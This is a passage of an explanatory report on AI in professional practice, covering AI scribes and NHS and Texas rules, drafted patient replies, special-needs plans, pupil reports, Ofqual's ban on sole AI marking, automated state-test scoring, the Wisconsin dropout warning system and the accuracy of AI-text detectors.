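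*Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports a non-randomised study of 8,581 American clinicians, in which those who adopted AI scribes spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation per eight scheduled hours. A doctor who sees 20 patients in eight hours would lose the whole saving by spending an extra 48 seconds checking each note.

Scribes may still be worth having if they make the work less tiring. Both trials found signs of less exhaustion. In Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, a researcher on the larger study says the time saved probably does not fully explain changes in burnout. A doctor may prefer looking at her patient to typing. However, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for time savings as low-certainty and notes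 that two products dominate the research on scribes.

### What the NHS requires

Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 scribes are in use. NHS England tells organisations to make sure users review and approve every output before any further action. Organisations must also complete the NHS safety case and a data-protection assessment, train staff, audit the notes and check that the product works for patients with different accents. Clinicians do not need a patient's explicit consent to use a scribe for that patient's care, but organisations must be open about the use of scribes, according to Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026).

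The latest change came on 29 July 2026, when the MHRA, the medical device regulator, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). NHS England has since updated its guidance to match. Whether a scribe is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which includes what the maker says in advertisements.

| Not a medical device | A medical device |
|---|---|
| Summarises the conversation for the clinician to review | Offers "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments |
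| Suggests codes for conditions that someone named aloud | Analyses dictation and test results to suggest a diagnosis |
| Drafts a discharge letter for the clinician to edit | Saves the transcript and orders tests without review |
| Summarises, and the maker advertises less paperwork | Summarises, and the maker advertises better diagnosis |

A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not help a maker who advertises the opposite. In the example above, a scribe designed to infer that ramipril caused the cough would be a device, while one that only wrote down the doctor's remark about ramipril would not.

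The guidance loosened the rules, which had required a scribe to be registered as a medical device in the lowest risk class to appear on the NHS list of suppliers. The Royal College of Physicians objects in *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* that scribes are "inference machines" because they decide what is important enough to include. It also fears that more of the responsibility for errors will fall on clinicians and hospitals.

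The college is right about selection. The MHRA's criterion covers a scribe that adds a diagnosis but not one that omits the patient's smoking history. Registration would have helped only modestly, because makers certify devices in the lowest class themselves. Its main benefit would have been to require makers to monitor their products and report serious incidents to the regulator. Without that duty, a hospital that audits its own notes may be the only one checking for omissions.

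*Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter from NHS England and the MHRA, tells hospital boards to assure themselves that staff validate AI output before anyone relies on it for care. The letter lists automation bias among the risks to consider, but does not set a time for review or an error rate at which a hospital should stop using a product.

### Texas's duty to review

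The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, allows a health care practitioner to use AI "for diagnostic purposes" only if she reviews all records created with it, in line with the state medical board's standards. She must also tell her patients that she uses it. Penalties reach $5,000 for a negligent violation and $25,000 for a knowing one.

It is unclear whether this duty covers an ordinary scribe, because the duty is a condition of using AI for diagnosis. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* refers to "diagnostic or other purposes", but the enacted condition mentions only "diagnostic purposes". A scribe that proposes a diagnosis is clearly covered, while one that only summarises may not be. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027, so an amendment before then is unlikely.

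### Drafted replies to patients

Many American health systems use language models to draft answers to patients' online messages. In a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors answered messages with the help of drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Depending on the error, between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor addressed all four errors. The simulation involved few doctors and no real patients, but the task was close to their daily work.

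A draft with no errors can also change what a doctor says. Chen and colleagues (2024) asked six cancer specialists to answer simulated patient messages, first unaided and then by editing drafts from GPT-4. The median length was 34 words for the doctors' own replies, 169 for the drafts and 160 for the edited replies. The edited replies were also closer in content to the drafts than to the doctors' own replies. The drafts contained more general education and advice, while the doctors' own replies more often told the patient to come in or take some other direct step.

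Some patients would prefer the longer answer, and a doctor with more time might have written it herself. The worry is that a draft may misjudge how urgent the problem is. In 7.1% of the assessments, the specialists thought that a draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, mostly for this reason. A doctor who edits a calm, helpful reply about managing a symptom at home may not stop to consider whether the patient needs urgent care instead.

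The drafts do not seem to save much time, either. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with access to drafts spent about 22% longer reading messages and wrote replies that were about 18% longer, with no significant change in the time they took to reply. Garcia and colleagues (2024) found no time saving at Stanford, although clinicians there reported less burden and exhaustion.

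### Special-needs plans

In England, a child who needs more help than a school can normally provide may get an education, health and care plan, which the local council must write. The Children and Families Act 2014 and its regulations require the council to seek advice from the parents, the school, an educational psychologist and health and social care staff. The plan must then specify the individual child's needs, the outcomes to aim for and the provision required. Under the government's code of practice, the plan should normally quantify that provision, for instance in hours of support. Parents get at least 15 days to comment on the draft.

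Companies such as Agilisys and Invision360 sell councils software that sorts professionals' reports into the sections of a plan and drafts the text. As with a scribe, the important judgements are what to keep and how to reword it. Suppose a speech therapist recommends "30 minutes a week, one to one, with a speech therapist", and the draft says "regular access to speech and language support". The draft reads well, but the council could satisfy it with a monthly group run by an assistant. Because the council must by law secure the special educational provision in the plan, the rewording has in effect cut what the child is entitled to.

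The council officer who checks the draft is in a weaker position than a doctor checking a note, because she has usually not assessed the child. She can compare the draft with the reports, but if both leave something out, she cannot supply it from memory. The parents and the professionals who wrote the reports are better placed to notice the omission, provided someone asks them.

There is little independent research on the quality of AI-drafted plans in England. Plans written by people are often poor, and parents win at least part of nearly all appeals that reach a tribunal hearing. The official figures do not separate plans that AI helped to draft, so they cannot be used to tell whether AI makes plans better or worse. Parents may not know that the council used AI.

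The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act, a US federal law, requires each individualized education program (IEP) to describe how the child is doing now, set measurable annual goals and list the services the school will provide. In *Endrew F. v. Douglas County School District* (2017), the Supreme Court held that an IEP must be reasonably calculated to enable progress appropriate in light of the child's circumstances. A team that includes the parents must write the IEP. Staff may bring a draft to the meeting but may not decide the plan beforehand, so a polished AI draft creates a legal risk if the team treats it as finished.

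In a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit group, 57% of special education teachers said they had used AI to help with an IEP or a similar disability plan in the 2024–25 school year, up from 39% a year earlier. About 15% had used it to write a whole plan.

Small studies suggest that the goals AI writes are at least as well formed as teachers' own. Rakap and Balikci (2024) randomly assigned 30 special education teachers to write goals for preschool children with autism with or without ChatGPT, and those who used it wrote better goals. Waterfield and colleagues (2025) found no significant difference between goals written with and without it. But the ratings in these studies mainly measure how well a goal is written. "Will read 80 words a minute by June" is specific and measurable, but only someone who knows the child can tell that it is the wrong goal because the child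 already reads fast enough and does not understand the text.

Some faults can be found only if someone compares many cases, as with Epic's sepsis alert. Common Sense Media, an organisation that reviews technology for families, tested AI tools for teachers in 2025 by requesting behaviour plans for invented pupils who differed only in name. Each plan looked reasonable by itself, but the plans differed on average between names that suggested a Black pupil and names that suggested a white one.

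### Pupil reports

State-maintained schools in England must send parents a written report at least once a year, covering the pupil's achievements, general progress and attendance. The rules do not specify who must write the sentences, and teachers used banks of stock comments long before AI. The Department for Education allows teachers to use generative AI but holds the person who produces a document and their school responsible for its content.

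Language models make generic comments harder to recognise because they vary the wording. They can also add details missing from the teacher's notes. Suppose a teacher types "good at fractions, quiet, rushes", and the tool returns, "Amira has a secure understanding of fractions and contributes thoughtfully when encouraged. She should take time to check her work." The last sentence is fair advice based on the notes, but nothing in them supports "contributes thoughtfully", and "secure" may be a formal grade in the school's assessment system.

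The teacher must first decide what Amira can do, how far she has progressed and what she should work on next. The tool can then put these decisions into sentences. Unlike the council officer, the teacher has watched the child all year and can check every claim from memory, but checking 30 reports in an evening takes patience. There is hardly any research on how accurate AI-drafted reports are, and complaints about them would normally go to the school, which does not have to publish the complaints. A head teacher could spot-check the finished reports by picking a few sentences and asking the teacher for an example of each from class.

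## May AI mark students' work, and what is reserved for teachers?

Most education authorities let AI help with marking, but they disagree on whether it may decide a mark that counts. England does not allow AI to be the only marker of a regulated qualification. In Texas, an automated engine alone scores most written answers in the state's school tests. For quizzes and homework, authorities usually allow AI marking if a teacher checks the result.

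### England's rule against a sole AI marker

In September 2023, Ofqual told awarding organisations (exam boards and other bodies that issue qualifications) that they may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work. The ban follows from existing rules. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* (2023) quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", using criteria to judge what a student has achieved. Software is not a person, so it cannot be an assessor, however accurate it is. Gateway, an awarding organisation, also applies the rule to work that colleges mark themselves.

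Ofqual (2024) gave a second, precautionary reason, that AI marking could be biased or inaccurate and that people might be unable to tell how it had arrived at a mark. Better technology could remove this reason but not the first, because Ofqual would still have to change its definition before software could mark alone.

Computers may still mark some papers by themselves. Ofqual does not count a program as AI if human experts set its marking grid and it cannot depart from that grid. A computer can therefore mark multiple-choice questions, because the examiners used their judgement when they wrote the questions and the answer key.

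It is unclear whether a rule against AI as the "sole" marker permits sampled review. If an engine marks every script and examiners check one in ten, the engine is the only marker of the rest. In *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, Williamson (2026) writes in one place that AI may not be the "sole or primary marker" but elsewhere mentions only a sole marker. She treats the amount of human involvement needed as an open regulatory question, so an exam board that relied on sampled review would be taking a risk.

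Ofqual updated its policy on 16 July 2026. *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from the British Association of Teachers of the Deaf (BATOD), reports Ofqual's statement that its "regulatory approach remains the same". The five objectives of fairness, validity, security, public confidence and innovation also stayed the same. Ofqual now introduces the policy by pointing to efficiency, productivity and growth, whereas in 2024 it put more emphasis on the new risks to coursework.

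### The grades of 2020

Ofqual has reason to be careful about public trust. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled exams and Ofqual designed a replacement. In each subject, teachers estimated the grade each student would probably have got and ranked the students. For all but small groups, Ofqual's algorithm used the ranking but not the estimated grades. It calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, mainly from the school's past results and the students' earlier attainment, and assigned them in rank order.

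An outstanding student at a school that had not recently produced a top grade could therefore be refused one, whatever her teacher thought of her work. Students in small groups largely kept the grades their teachers gave them, which helped independent schools, where classes are often small. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at independent schools, compared with 2.0 at comprehensives.

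Students protested, and the government withdrew the A-level results four days after they came out. Students then received their teacher's grade, or the algorithm's if it was higher. As a result, the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter to more than a third. Ofqual had been right that teachers' grades were generous on average, but it was wrong to correct for this by giving students grades that depended too little on their own work.

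### How marking engines differ

Automated marking is older than language models. A classical engine measures features that its designers have chosen, such as the range of vocabulary or the number of grammatical errors, and combines them with a formula like this:

*predicted mark* = *a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a feature of the essay, and each *b* is its weight. The designers find the weights by fitting the formula to essays that people have already marked. Anyone with the right training can see from the weights why an essay got its mark.

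A neural network also learns from marked scripts, but it forms its own features, which people usually can't interpret. A general-purpose language model needs no marked scripts. The exam board gives it the mark scheme, perhaps with a few examples, and it generates a mark. The table adapts Williamson's comparison.

| | Feature-based engine | Trained network | Language model given a mark scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
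| Needs marked scripts for training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Experts can trace how it produced a mark | Yes | No | No |
| Same script always gets the same mark | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Exam board can control the training data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main source of learned bias | Human marks | Human marks | The model's general training data |

Developers can also fine-tune a language model on marked scripts. Such a model can pick up bias from both sources.

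Language models are the least transparent of these systems, but they suit England's exams best because they can mark a question without first being trained on marked answers to it. Exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never test them on students beforehand, so there are no marked answers for training other engines. A board that wants evidence that a language model marks this year's questions properly still needs examiners to mark a good number of the answers first, which reduces the saving. Most scripts are also handwritten, so software would have to convert them to text before any engine could mark them.

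Language-model engines can fail in ways that a human marker would not. In tests that Williamson cites, engines built on the language model BERT were more likely than a classical engine to give undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words or to fluent nonsense on the right topic. A board would also struggle to show that a model had considered everything a student wrote, as Ofqual's rules require. The board could prove that it fed in the whole script, but not that the second half affected the mark.

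Opacity matters most when a student disputes a mark. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) lists the difficulty of challenging AI marks among the reasons the technology is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". As with medical advice, the reasons a model writes for a mark may not be what produced it.

This objection has limits, because a human reviewer can read the script, compare it with the mark scheme and correct an unreasonable mark without knowing how the engine worked. But she cannot tell whether the same fault affected thousands of other students, most of whom will never ask for a review.

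### Where a person could fit in

People could take several roles alongside an engine, and Williamson finds a difficulty with each.

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Engine marks, and a person reviews every script | Produces good data on the engine's errors | Saves no work, and the reviewer may lean towards the engine's mark |
| Engine marks, and a person checks a sample | Saves most of the marking | One bad mark may mean re-marking everything |
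| Engine marks most scripts and sends unusual ones to people | Uses people where the engine is weak | Students are marked to slightly different standards |
| Person marks, and the engine marks separately as a check | The person forms her own view first | Saves little or no work |
| Engine marks, and specialists monitor the statistics | Can reveal a general drift in marks | Nobody reads the individual script |

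The fourth arrangement, which Ofqual prefers to the others, is quality assurance. If the two marks differ by more than a set amount, a senior examiner looks at the script. According to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss ‘signals anxiety’ to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*, Ofqual's chief regulator, Sir Ian Bauckham, told MPs in January 2026 that AI could also detect unexpected patterns in examiners' marking. For example, it might show that an examiner becomes harsher every evening.

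AI marking is attractive because exams need so many markers. Schools Week reported that England needed about 70,000 for 15 million scripts in 2023. Using AI only to check human marking would keep human judgement central and make the marking more reliable, but exam boards would still need just as many markers.

### Why agreement with examiners is not enough

Developers usually test a marking engine by comparing its marks with those of human examiners. A high rate of agreement can mean very little if most students receive the same mark. Suppose a question is worth one mark and examiners award it to 900 students out of 1,000. An engine that gives everyone the mark agrees with the examiners 90% of the time without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

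Researchers therefore often report kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected from how often each marker gives each mark. In the example both are 0.9, so kappa is zero. For essays, researchers tend to use a weighted version that treats a five-mark disagreement as worse than a one-mark disagreement.

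Even a high kappa does not show that the engine rewards the right things. Good essays are often longer than weak ones, so an engine that relied heavily on length could match examiners quite well. Once students knew this, they would write more, and the engine's marks would no longer match the examiners' when the marks counted. Williamson warns that tests can miss this problem if the students do not know that an engine will mark their essays.

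An average can also hide unfairness to a small group. If an engine agrees with examiners on 98% of 950 students but only 60% of the other 50, overall agreement is still about 96%. Johnson and Zhang (2024) found a warning sign of this when they asked GPT-4o to score essays without giving it examples. The model gave lower scores than people did, and the gap was widest for Asian American students. The researchers could not identify the cause.

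A mark is valid if it supports the conclusions people draw from it, such as that a student can construct an argument. To show this, a board needs evidence about what the engine gives marks for, how it marks different groups of students and how its marks relate to other evidence of the same ability. The board also needs to know that the human marks were sound, because an engine that reproduces poor marking also marks poorly.

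Human examiners also disagree with one another, but each examiner's errors affect only the scripts she marks. With 15 million scripts and 70,000 markers, that is about 214 scripts on average. An examiner who misunderstands an unusual answer may harm a few students, whereas if a single engine marks every script and makes the same error, every student who writes that answer loses the mark.

### Engines that score American state tests

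American states used automated scoring long before ChatGPT. In 2019, the news site Motherboard counted at least 21 that used it in some form. Unlike England's exams, these tests use questions that states have already tried out on students, so states can train a scoring engine on real answers to the same question.

Texas introduced an engine for the written answers in its STAAR tests in December 2023. *The Texas Tribune* reported in April 2024 that the state had trained it on about 3,000 responses, each of which people had scored twice. The engine scores all the responses first, and people then rescore about a quarter. They receive three sorts of response:

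- those on which the engine has low confidence
- those it cannot process normally, such as answers full of slang or in another language
- a random sample.

The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers instead of 6,000, and to save $15–20 million a year.

The random sample is important because routing by confidence catches errors only in responses the engine marks with low confidence. A response marked wrongly with high confidence reaches a person only if it is picked in the random sample or someone complains.

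It is hard to tell from public figures how well this works. After the state introduced the engine, about eight in ten essays in one high-school English test scored zero, compared with about a quarter the previous spring. The state pointed out that many students who sit the autumn test have failed it before, which could explain much of the difference. Dallas's school district later sent thousands of tests back for rescoring and said that more than 40% of them gained marks. That figure is not the engine's error rate, because a district challenges the scores it finds most doubtful. But a family that cannot judge which scores are doubtful, or does not want to risk the $50 fee for an unsuccessful challenge, has less protection against a wrong score.

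A clearer failure came to light in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025, when a teacher in Lowell read her third-graders' essays from the state test and found that the preliminary scores did not match the quality of the writing. Her district alerted the state. According to the television station NBC10 Boston, the contractor, Cognia, found what the state called a temporary technical issue and rescored about 1,400 essays from 145 districts, or about 0.2% of some 750,000 essays. The state corrected the scores before the final results came out.

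People were supposed to read 10% of the essays a second time. If that sample was random, it should have contained about 140 of the 1,400 faulty scores, so it is surprising that a teacher had to find the problem. The fault may have occurred after the second reading, or the readers' disagreements may not have reached anyone who looked for a pattern. In either case, besides drawing a sample, someone needed to compare the scores the state was about to release with the human readers' scores.

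The teacher could find the error because she had the essays and knew the children. States that use automated scoring should give schools access to their students' essays before results become final.

### How well do language models mark?

Recent studies show that language models give plausible marks that often differ from teachers'. Flodén (2025) had ChatGPT 3.5 mark 463 answers from three master's-level exams, each at least three times. Of its final exam scores, 70% were within 10% of the teacher's, but it gave the same grade in only 30% of cases and a neighbouring grade in another 45%. The model tended not to give very high or very low marks, and it did worse on questions closely tied to the lectures, which it had no access to.

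Seßler, Fürstenberg and colleagues (2025) compared five models with 37 teachers on 20 essays by German pupils in years 7 and 8. Overall ratings from the best model, OpenAI's o1, had a correlation of 0.74 with the teachers'. That is fairly strong, but correlation only measures whether the essays come out in a similar order, so a model could rank every essay correctly and still give each one two marks too many. The models were better at judging language than content.

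These models are now old, and newer ones would probably agree with teachers more closely. That would help with accuracy but would not by itself answer the questions about validity. Two teachers might also differ from each other as much as the teachers in Flodén's study differed from ChatGPT, so a model that disagrees with one teacher is not always wrong.

Kortemeyer and Nöhl (2025) used AI to mark a university physics exam and varied how sure the system had to be before its mark stood. The AI's marks explained about 91% of the variation in the human marks when it handled half of the marking, and about 96% when it handled only the clearest fifth. An exam board can therefore increase accuracy by giving more scripts to people, and it should decide how much accuracy it wants before calculating the saving.

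Short answers are easier for AI to mark than essays. Williamson cites a 2024 study by Henkel and colleagues in which GPT-4 matched expert markers on short reading-comprehension answers. Even so, the researchers recommended using GPT-4 only for low-stakes tests.

### Marking with a suggestion in view

A teacher who marks with AI usually sees its suggestion on the screen, but researchers have studied this less than models marking alone. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave markers a language model's scores and comments on English essays. Inexperienced markers' agreement with the reference scores rose from a weighted kappa of 0.53 to 0.66, and experienced markers' agreement rose too.

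This is good news for a school with many new teachers, but it does not show that those teachers would catch the model's mistakes. Researchers would have to test that by planting wrong suggestions, as they did with doctors.

Counting how often teachers override the software would not show how much it influences their marks. Suppose a teacher would have given an essay 11 out of 20 on her own, but the software proposes 14. She finds this generous and settles on 13. This is recorded as an override, even though the suggestion raised her mark by two points. A school can detect this influence only if she sometimes marks essays before seeing the software's suggestion.

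### The industry's case for wider use

The assessment industry argues that critics compare AI with an ideal examiner who does not exist. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, by the e-Assessment Association, the professional body for digital assessment, cites human fatigue, inconsistency and "marker drift", which is why exam boards already use moderation and double marking. Ofqual's own research supports the claim that human marking is inconsistent. In 2018 it estimated that a student had about a 96% chance of receiving the grade a senior examiner would have given in mathematics, but only about a 52% chance in A-level English language and literature.

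The association also describes a project in which AI agreed with moderated marks more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses. The system sent responses it was unsure how to mark to people and kept a record of every decision. The association does not name the project or report what kind of questions it covered, so we can't tell whether 91% is impressive. Faster marking could also make exams cheaper and bring earlier results, which would matter to students waiting for a university place.

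Some philosophers argue that people cannot fully explain their own judgements, so it is unfair to demand more of machines. Williamson sets out Maclure's reply that institutions exist to make up for the weaknesses of individuals. An examiner works within a system of training, common standards and monitoring, and a student relies on the whole system. This is a fair reply to the claim that human marking is equally opaque, but it does not rule out including a marking engine in such a system.

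The industry's argument is strongest for checking human marks, and for short answers where examiners can list the acceptable points. For essays, greater consistency could mean repeating the same mistake. Students may also mind such mistakes more than random ones, because systematic errors look like bias. Ofqual's rule is reasonable until exam boards have tested the industry's argument. They could do this without risk to anyone by running an AI marker alongside human markers for several years and publishing the disagreements by subject and by group of students.

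RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* reports that some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's requirements seem to allow. RM sells assessment software, so it has an interest in faster adoption.

### Practice feedback and marks that count

Authorities are more relaxed about AI marking practice work because marking errors there are easier to correct. If software wrongly tells a pupil that her paragraph lacks evidence, she can ask the teacher the next day. But if it gives her the wrong mark in a final exam, she may lose a university place before anyone corrects it. The EU AI Act makes a similar distinction in defining which marking tools are high-risk.

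England's Department for Education supports AI for feedback and routine marking. BBC News reported in June 2025 that the department, in its training materials for teachers, limited AI marking to "low-stakes" work such as quizzes and homework and told teachers to check the results. The awarding organisations' rules apply to coursework that counts towards a qualification. City & Guilds' *Using AI with confidence* makes assessors fully accountable for their marks and feedback even when they use AI.

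UNESCO, the UN's education agency, warns in its 2023 guidance on generative AI against handing accountability for high-stakes decisions to these systems. Its 2024 competency framework says teachers should remain responsible for decisions about teaching and assessment. Neither document binds governments or lists the tasks that only a teacher may do.

American federal guidance is also general, since states and districts run the schools. A 2023 report by the Department of Education rejected the idea that AI should replace teachers and called for "humans in the loop". In July 2025, under a new administration, the department told schools they could spend federal grants on AI, and that educators should lead its use and not be replaced by it. A state can use software to score its tests and still follow this guidance, because it covers the teacher's role and doesn't address who marks exams.

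The Chinese education ministry's 2025 guidelines on generative AI in schools forbid teachers to use it as a substitute for themselves in core teaching. They also forbid primary pupils to use open-ended content generators on their own. Pupils may not hand in AI-generated text as their own homework.

These authorities are clearer that teachers are responsible than about which tasks only teachers may do. A teacher can be accountable for thirty marks that she barely looked at, so it would be more useful to ask what she needs to have read herself. She probably does not need to mark every spelling quiz. But if a mark will affect a pupil's grade or set, she should have read enough of the pupil's work to justify the mark without relying on the software.

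Teachers also learn what their pupils have misunderstood by marking practice work. If twenty pupils confuse mass with weight, their teacher will notice it while marking their homework and can explain the difference again. Software can give her a summary, but only of the errors it recognised. Williamson raises a related concern about exams. Many examiners are practising teachers, who take what they learn from marking back to their classrooms. If exam boards stopped employing them, schools would lose some of that expertise, and fewer people would be able to tell when software had marked badly.

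## May AI flag students as at risk, as cheating or as in distress?

Schools and universities may generally use AI to flag students for any of these reasons, although Nevada bans public schools from letting AI take over a counsellor's mental-health work. Flags are harder to check than marks because they concern things a teacher cannot see, such as whether a pupil will finish school, who wrote a text or how a pupil feels.

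### From school records to a risk label

The best-studied dropout warning system is Wisconsin's, known as DEWS. From 2012 to 2023, the state gave schools a score from 0 to 100 for each pupil in the middle grades, estimating the pupil's chance of finishing high school on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists the main inputs as the previous year's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test results. The model also used the pupil's school and demographic details. Each year the state trained new models on the five most recent year groups with known graduation results.

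Each pupil's risk label depended on their score, its margin of error (usually about 3 points) and a cut-off of 78.5. With a 3-point margin, a score of 74 meant high risk, because even 77 is below the cut-off. A score of 77 meant moderate risk, because the range from 74 to 80 includes the cut-off. A score of 83 meant low risk, because even 80 is above it. The department chose the cut-off to balance the number of pupils in each category, and schools could set their own.

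*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the labels given to about 215,000 eighth-graders with what later happened to them. The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the paper's rounded figures.

| Label | Pupils per 1,000 | Share who graduated on time | Pupils who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 110 | Just under 70% | About 33 |
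| Moderate risk | 60 | 83% | About 10 |
| Low risk | 830 | Nearly 97% | About 25 |

The labels clearly separate pupils by risk. In a random pair of one graduate and one non-graduate, the graduate would have had the higher score about 80% of the time. But more than two-thirds of the pupils labelled high-risk graduated on time, and about half of those who did not graduate had a different label.

As with marking engines, a single accuracy figure can hide how many students a system misses. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) gives an invented example of a system that correctly classifies 93% of 1,000 physics students but misses 20 of the 50 who fail.

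The scores also rated non-white pupils as lower risk than white pupils who were equally likely to graduate, a fault no counsellor could have found by looking at one pupil. Among pupils whose real graduation rate was 80%, white pupils had scores of around 35 and non-white pupils around 60. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score would therefore have reached the white pupils first.

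### Did the flags help anyone graduate?

The researchers compared pupils whose scores fell just on either side of a cut-off, because flagged pupils as a group were already more likely to drop out than the rest. Pupils near the cut-off are nearly alike, so any sudden difference in their graduation rates should come from the label. Among 1,888 pupils near the boundary between moderate and high risk, the high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 11.6, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all.

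It is hard to know why, because the label was only a prompt for schools to act. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for using the scores and did not systematically record how schools responded. One flagged pupil might have got a tutor and another no help. An earlier randomised trial of a warning system in 73 schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades.

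Perdomo and colleagues argue that Wisconsin could have done just as well by using school and district, rather than individual scores, to choose whom to help. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. This is a strong argument about where to send money, but it is less useful to a counsellor deciding which of her own pupils to see first. But she may not need machine learning for that. Mathematica's *Predicting Which Students Are At Risk for Near-Term Academic Problems* found that simple flags based on past performance were about as accurate as an algorithm with more data. Simple flags also let a teacher see why a pupil is on the list.

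Wisconsin withdrew the scores in October 2023 to explore tools that better met schools' needs, and the department still says on its page that the system's future is under evaluation.

### What does a teacher add, and what does the flag do to her?

A teacher can add the reasons behind a pupil's records. Two pupils might each have missed 25 days last year, one because of a broken leg that has healed and the other because he looks after his mother. Their attendance data are the same, but only the second pupil is likely to miss school again. A teacher may also know that a pupil's father lost his job last week, which last year's records cannot show. The Wisconsin department therefore called its score "a starting point for inquiry".

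A flag can also change how a teacher sees a pupil. Papageorge, Gershenson and Kang (2018), in *Teacher Expectations Matter*, found that teachers' expectations can become self-fulfilling, and experts interviewed for *Lost in Translation* (2022) warned that risk scores can stigmatise students and discourage them. Neither work measured the effect of an actual flag in a class. The Wisconsin results make a large harm unlikely, at least for pupils near the cut-off, because the bottom of the range was a fall of only 2 points.

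The evidence on reports that flag students' work as AI-written is more direct. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, asked 214 university teachers to assess the same Chinese-language paper alongside a fictitious AI-detection report, which gave a detection rate of either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw the 87% rate gave the paper lower marks and rated its originality, language and logical structure lower. Red highlighting strengthened several of these effects.

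The experiment used one paper and no real students. Only 16 of the teachers had used such a tool before, so experienced users might react less. Still, a teacher can easily avoid the problem by marking the essay before she opens the report. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, an experiment with trainee teachers, supports marking first.

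### Can a detector show who wrote an essay?

An AI-text detector estimates whether a text resembles AI writing or human writing, based on examples of both. A teacher can confirm a plagiarism checker's result by comparing the student's text with the source it found, but a detector gives her no source to compare.

How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on how many students cheat. In an invented example, students submit 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by AI. The detector flags 80% of the AI-written essays and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

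| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Written by the student | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Total | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Of the 98 flags, 18 are false, so almost one in five flagged students is innocent, even though the detector wrongly flags only one in 50 honest students. If AI had written only 20 of the essays, the same detector would flag 16 students correctly and about 20 wrongly.

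The best commercial detectors now raise far fewer false alarms than this. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that the detector Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written scientific abstracts. At that rate, 900 honest essays would most likely produce no false flags. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested three detectors on 495 passages written before ChatGPT existed. According to The Decoder, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%. Zero flags in 495 passages is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, or about five false flags among the 900 essays.

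Other detectors are much worse. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78% of human text. Chicago Booth reports that even commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words. In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven detectors then in use wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers. Newer detectors may be more accurate, but a college with many international students should check this before relying on one.

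A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on its settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on real applications from before ChatGPT. GPTZero rarely gave these its plain "AI" label, but false alarms rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" results and accepted less certain ones. A university that treats "mixed" as suspicious may therefore have a much higher false-alarm rate than the one it read about when it bought the tool.

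Students also submit many pieces of work. If errors are independent, a false-flag rate of 0.1% gives an honest student about a 4% chance of at least one false flag over 40 assignments, and a rate of 2% gives her a 55% chance. But if her natural style resembles AI writing, she may get several false flags, and a second one would then add little to the case against her.

Detectors with low false-alarm rates can still miss a lot of cheating. Pangram missed 26.5% to 45.2% of abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field. In Epoch AI's test, the detectors missed at most 0.7% of text from simple prompts, but they missed many more passages when the AI imitated a particular author. Detectors will probably flag a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer, but she has a better chance of avoiding a flag if she gives the chatbot samples of her own writing to imitate.

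*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) collects the near-perfect accuracy figures that vendors advertise. These figures mostly apply to text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, but much student writing mixes the two. Even a correct flag does not prove misconduct if the university allows students to correct their grammar with AI.

### When the report is the whole case

According to internal documents seen by the Australian broadcaster ABC, Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI detector was the only evidence.

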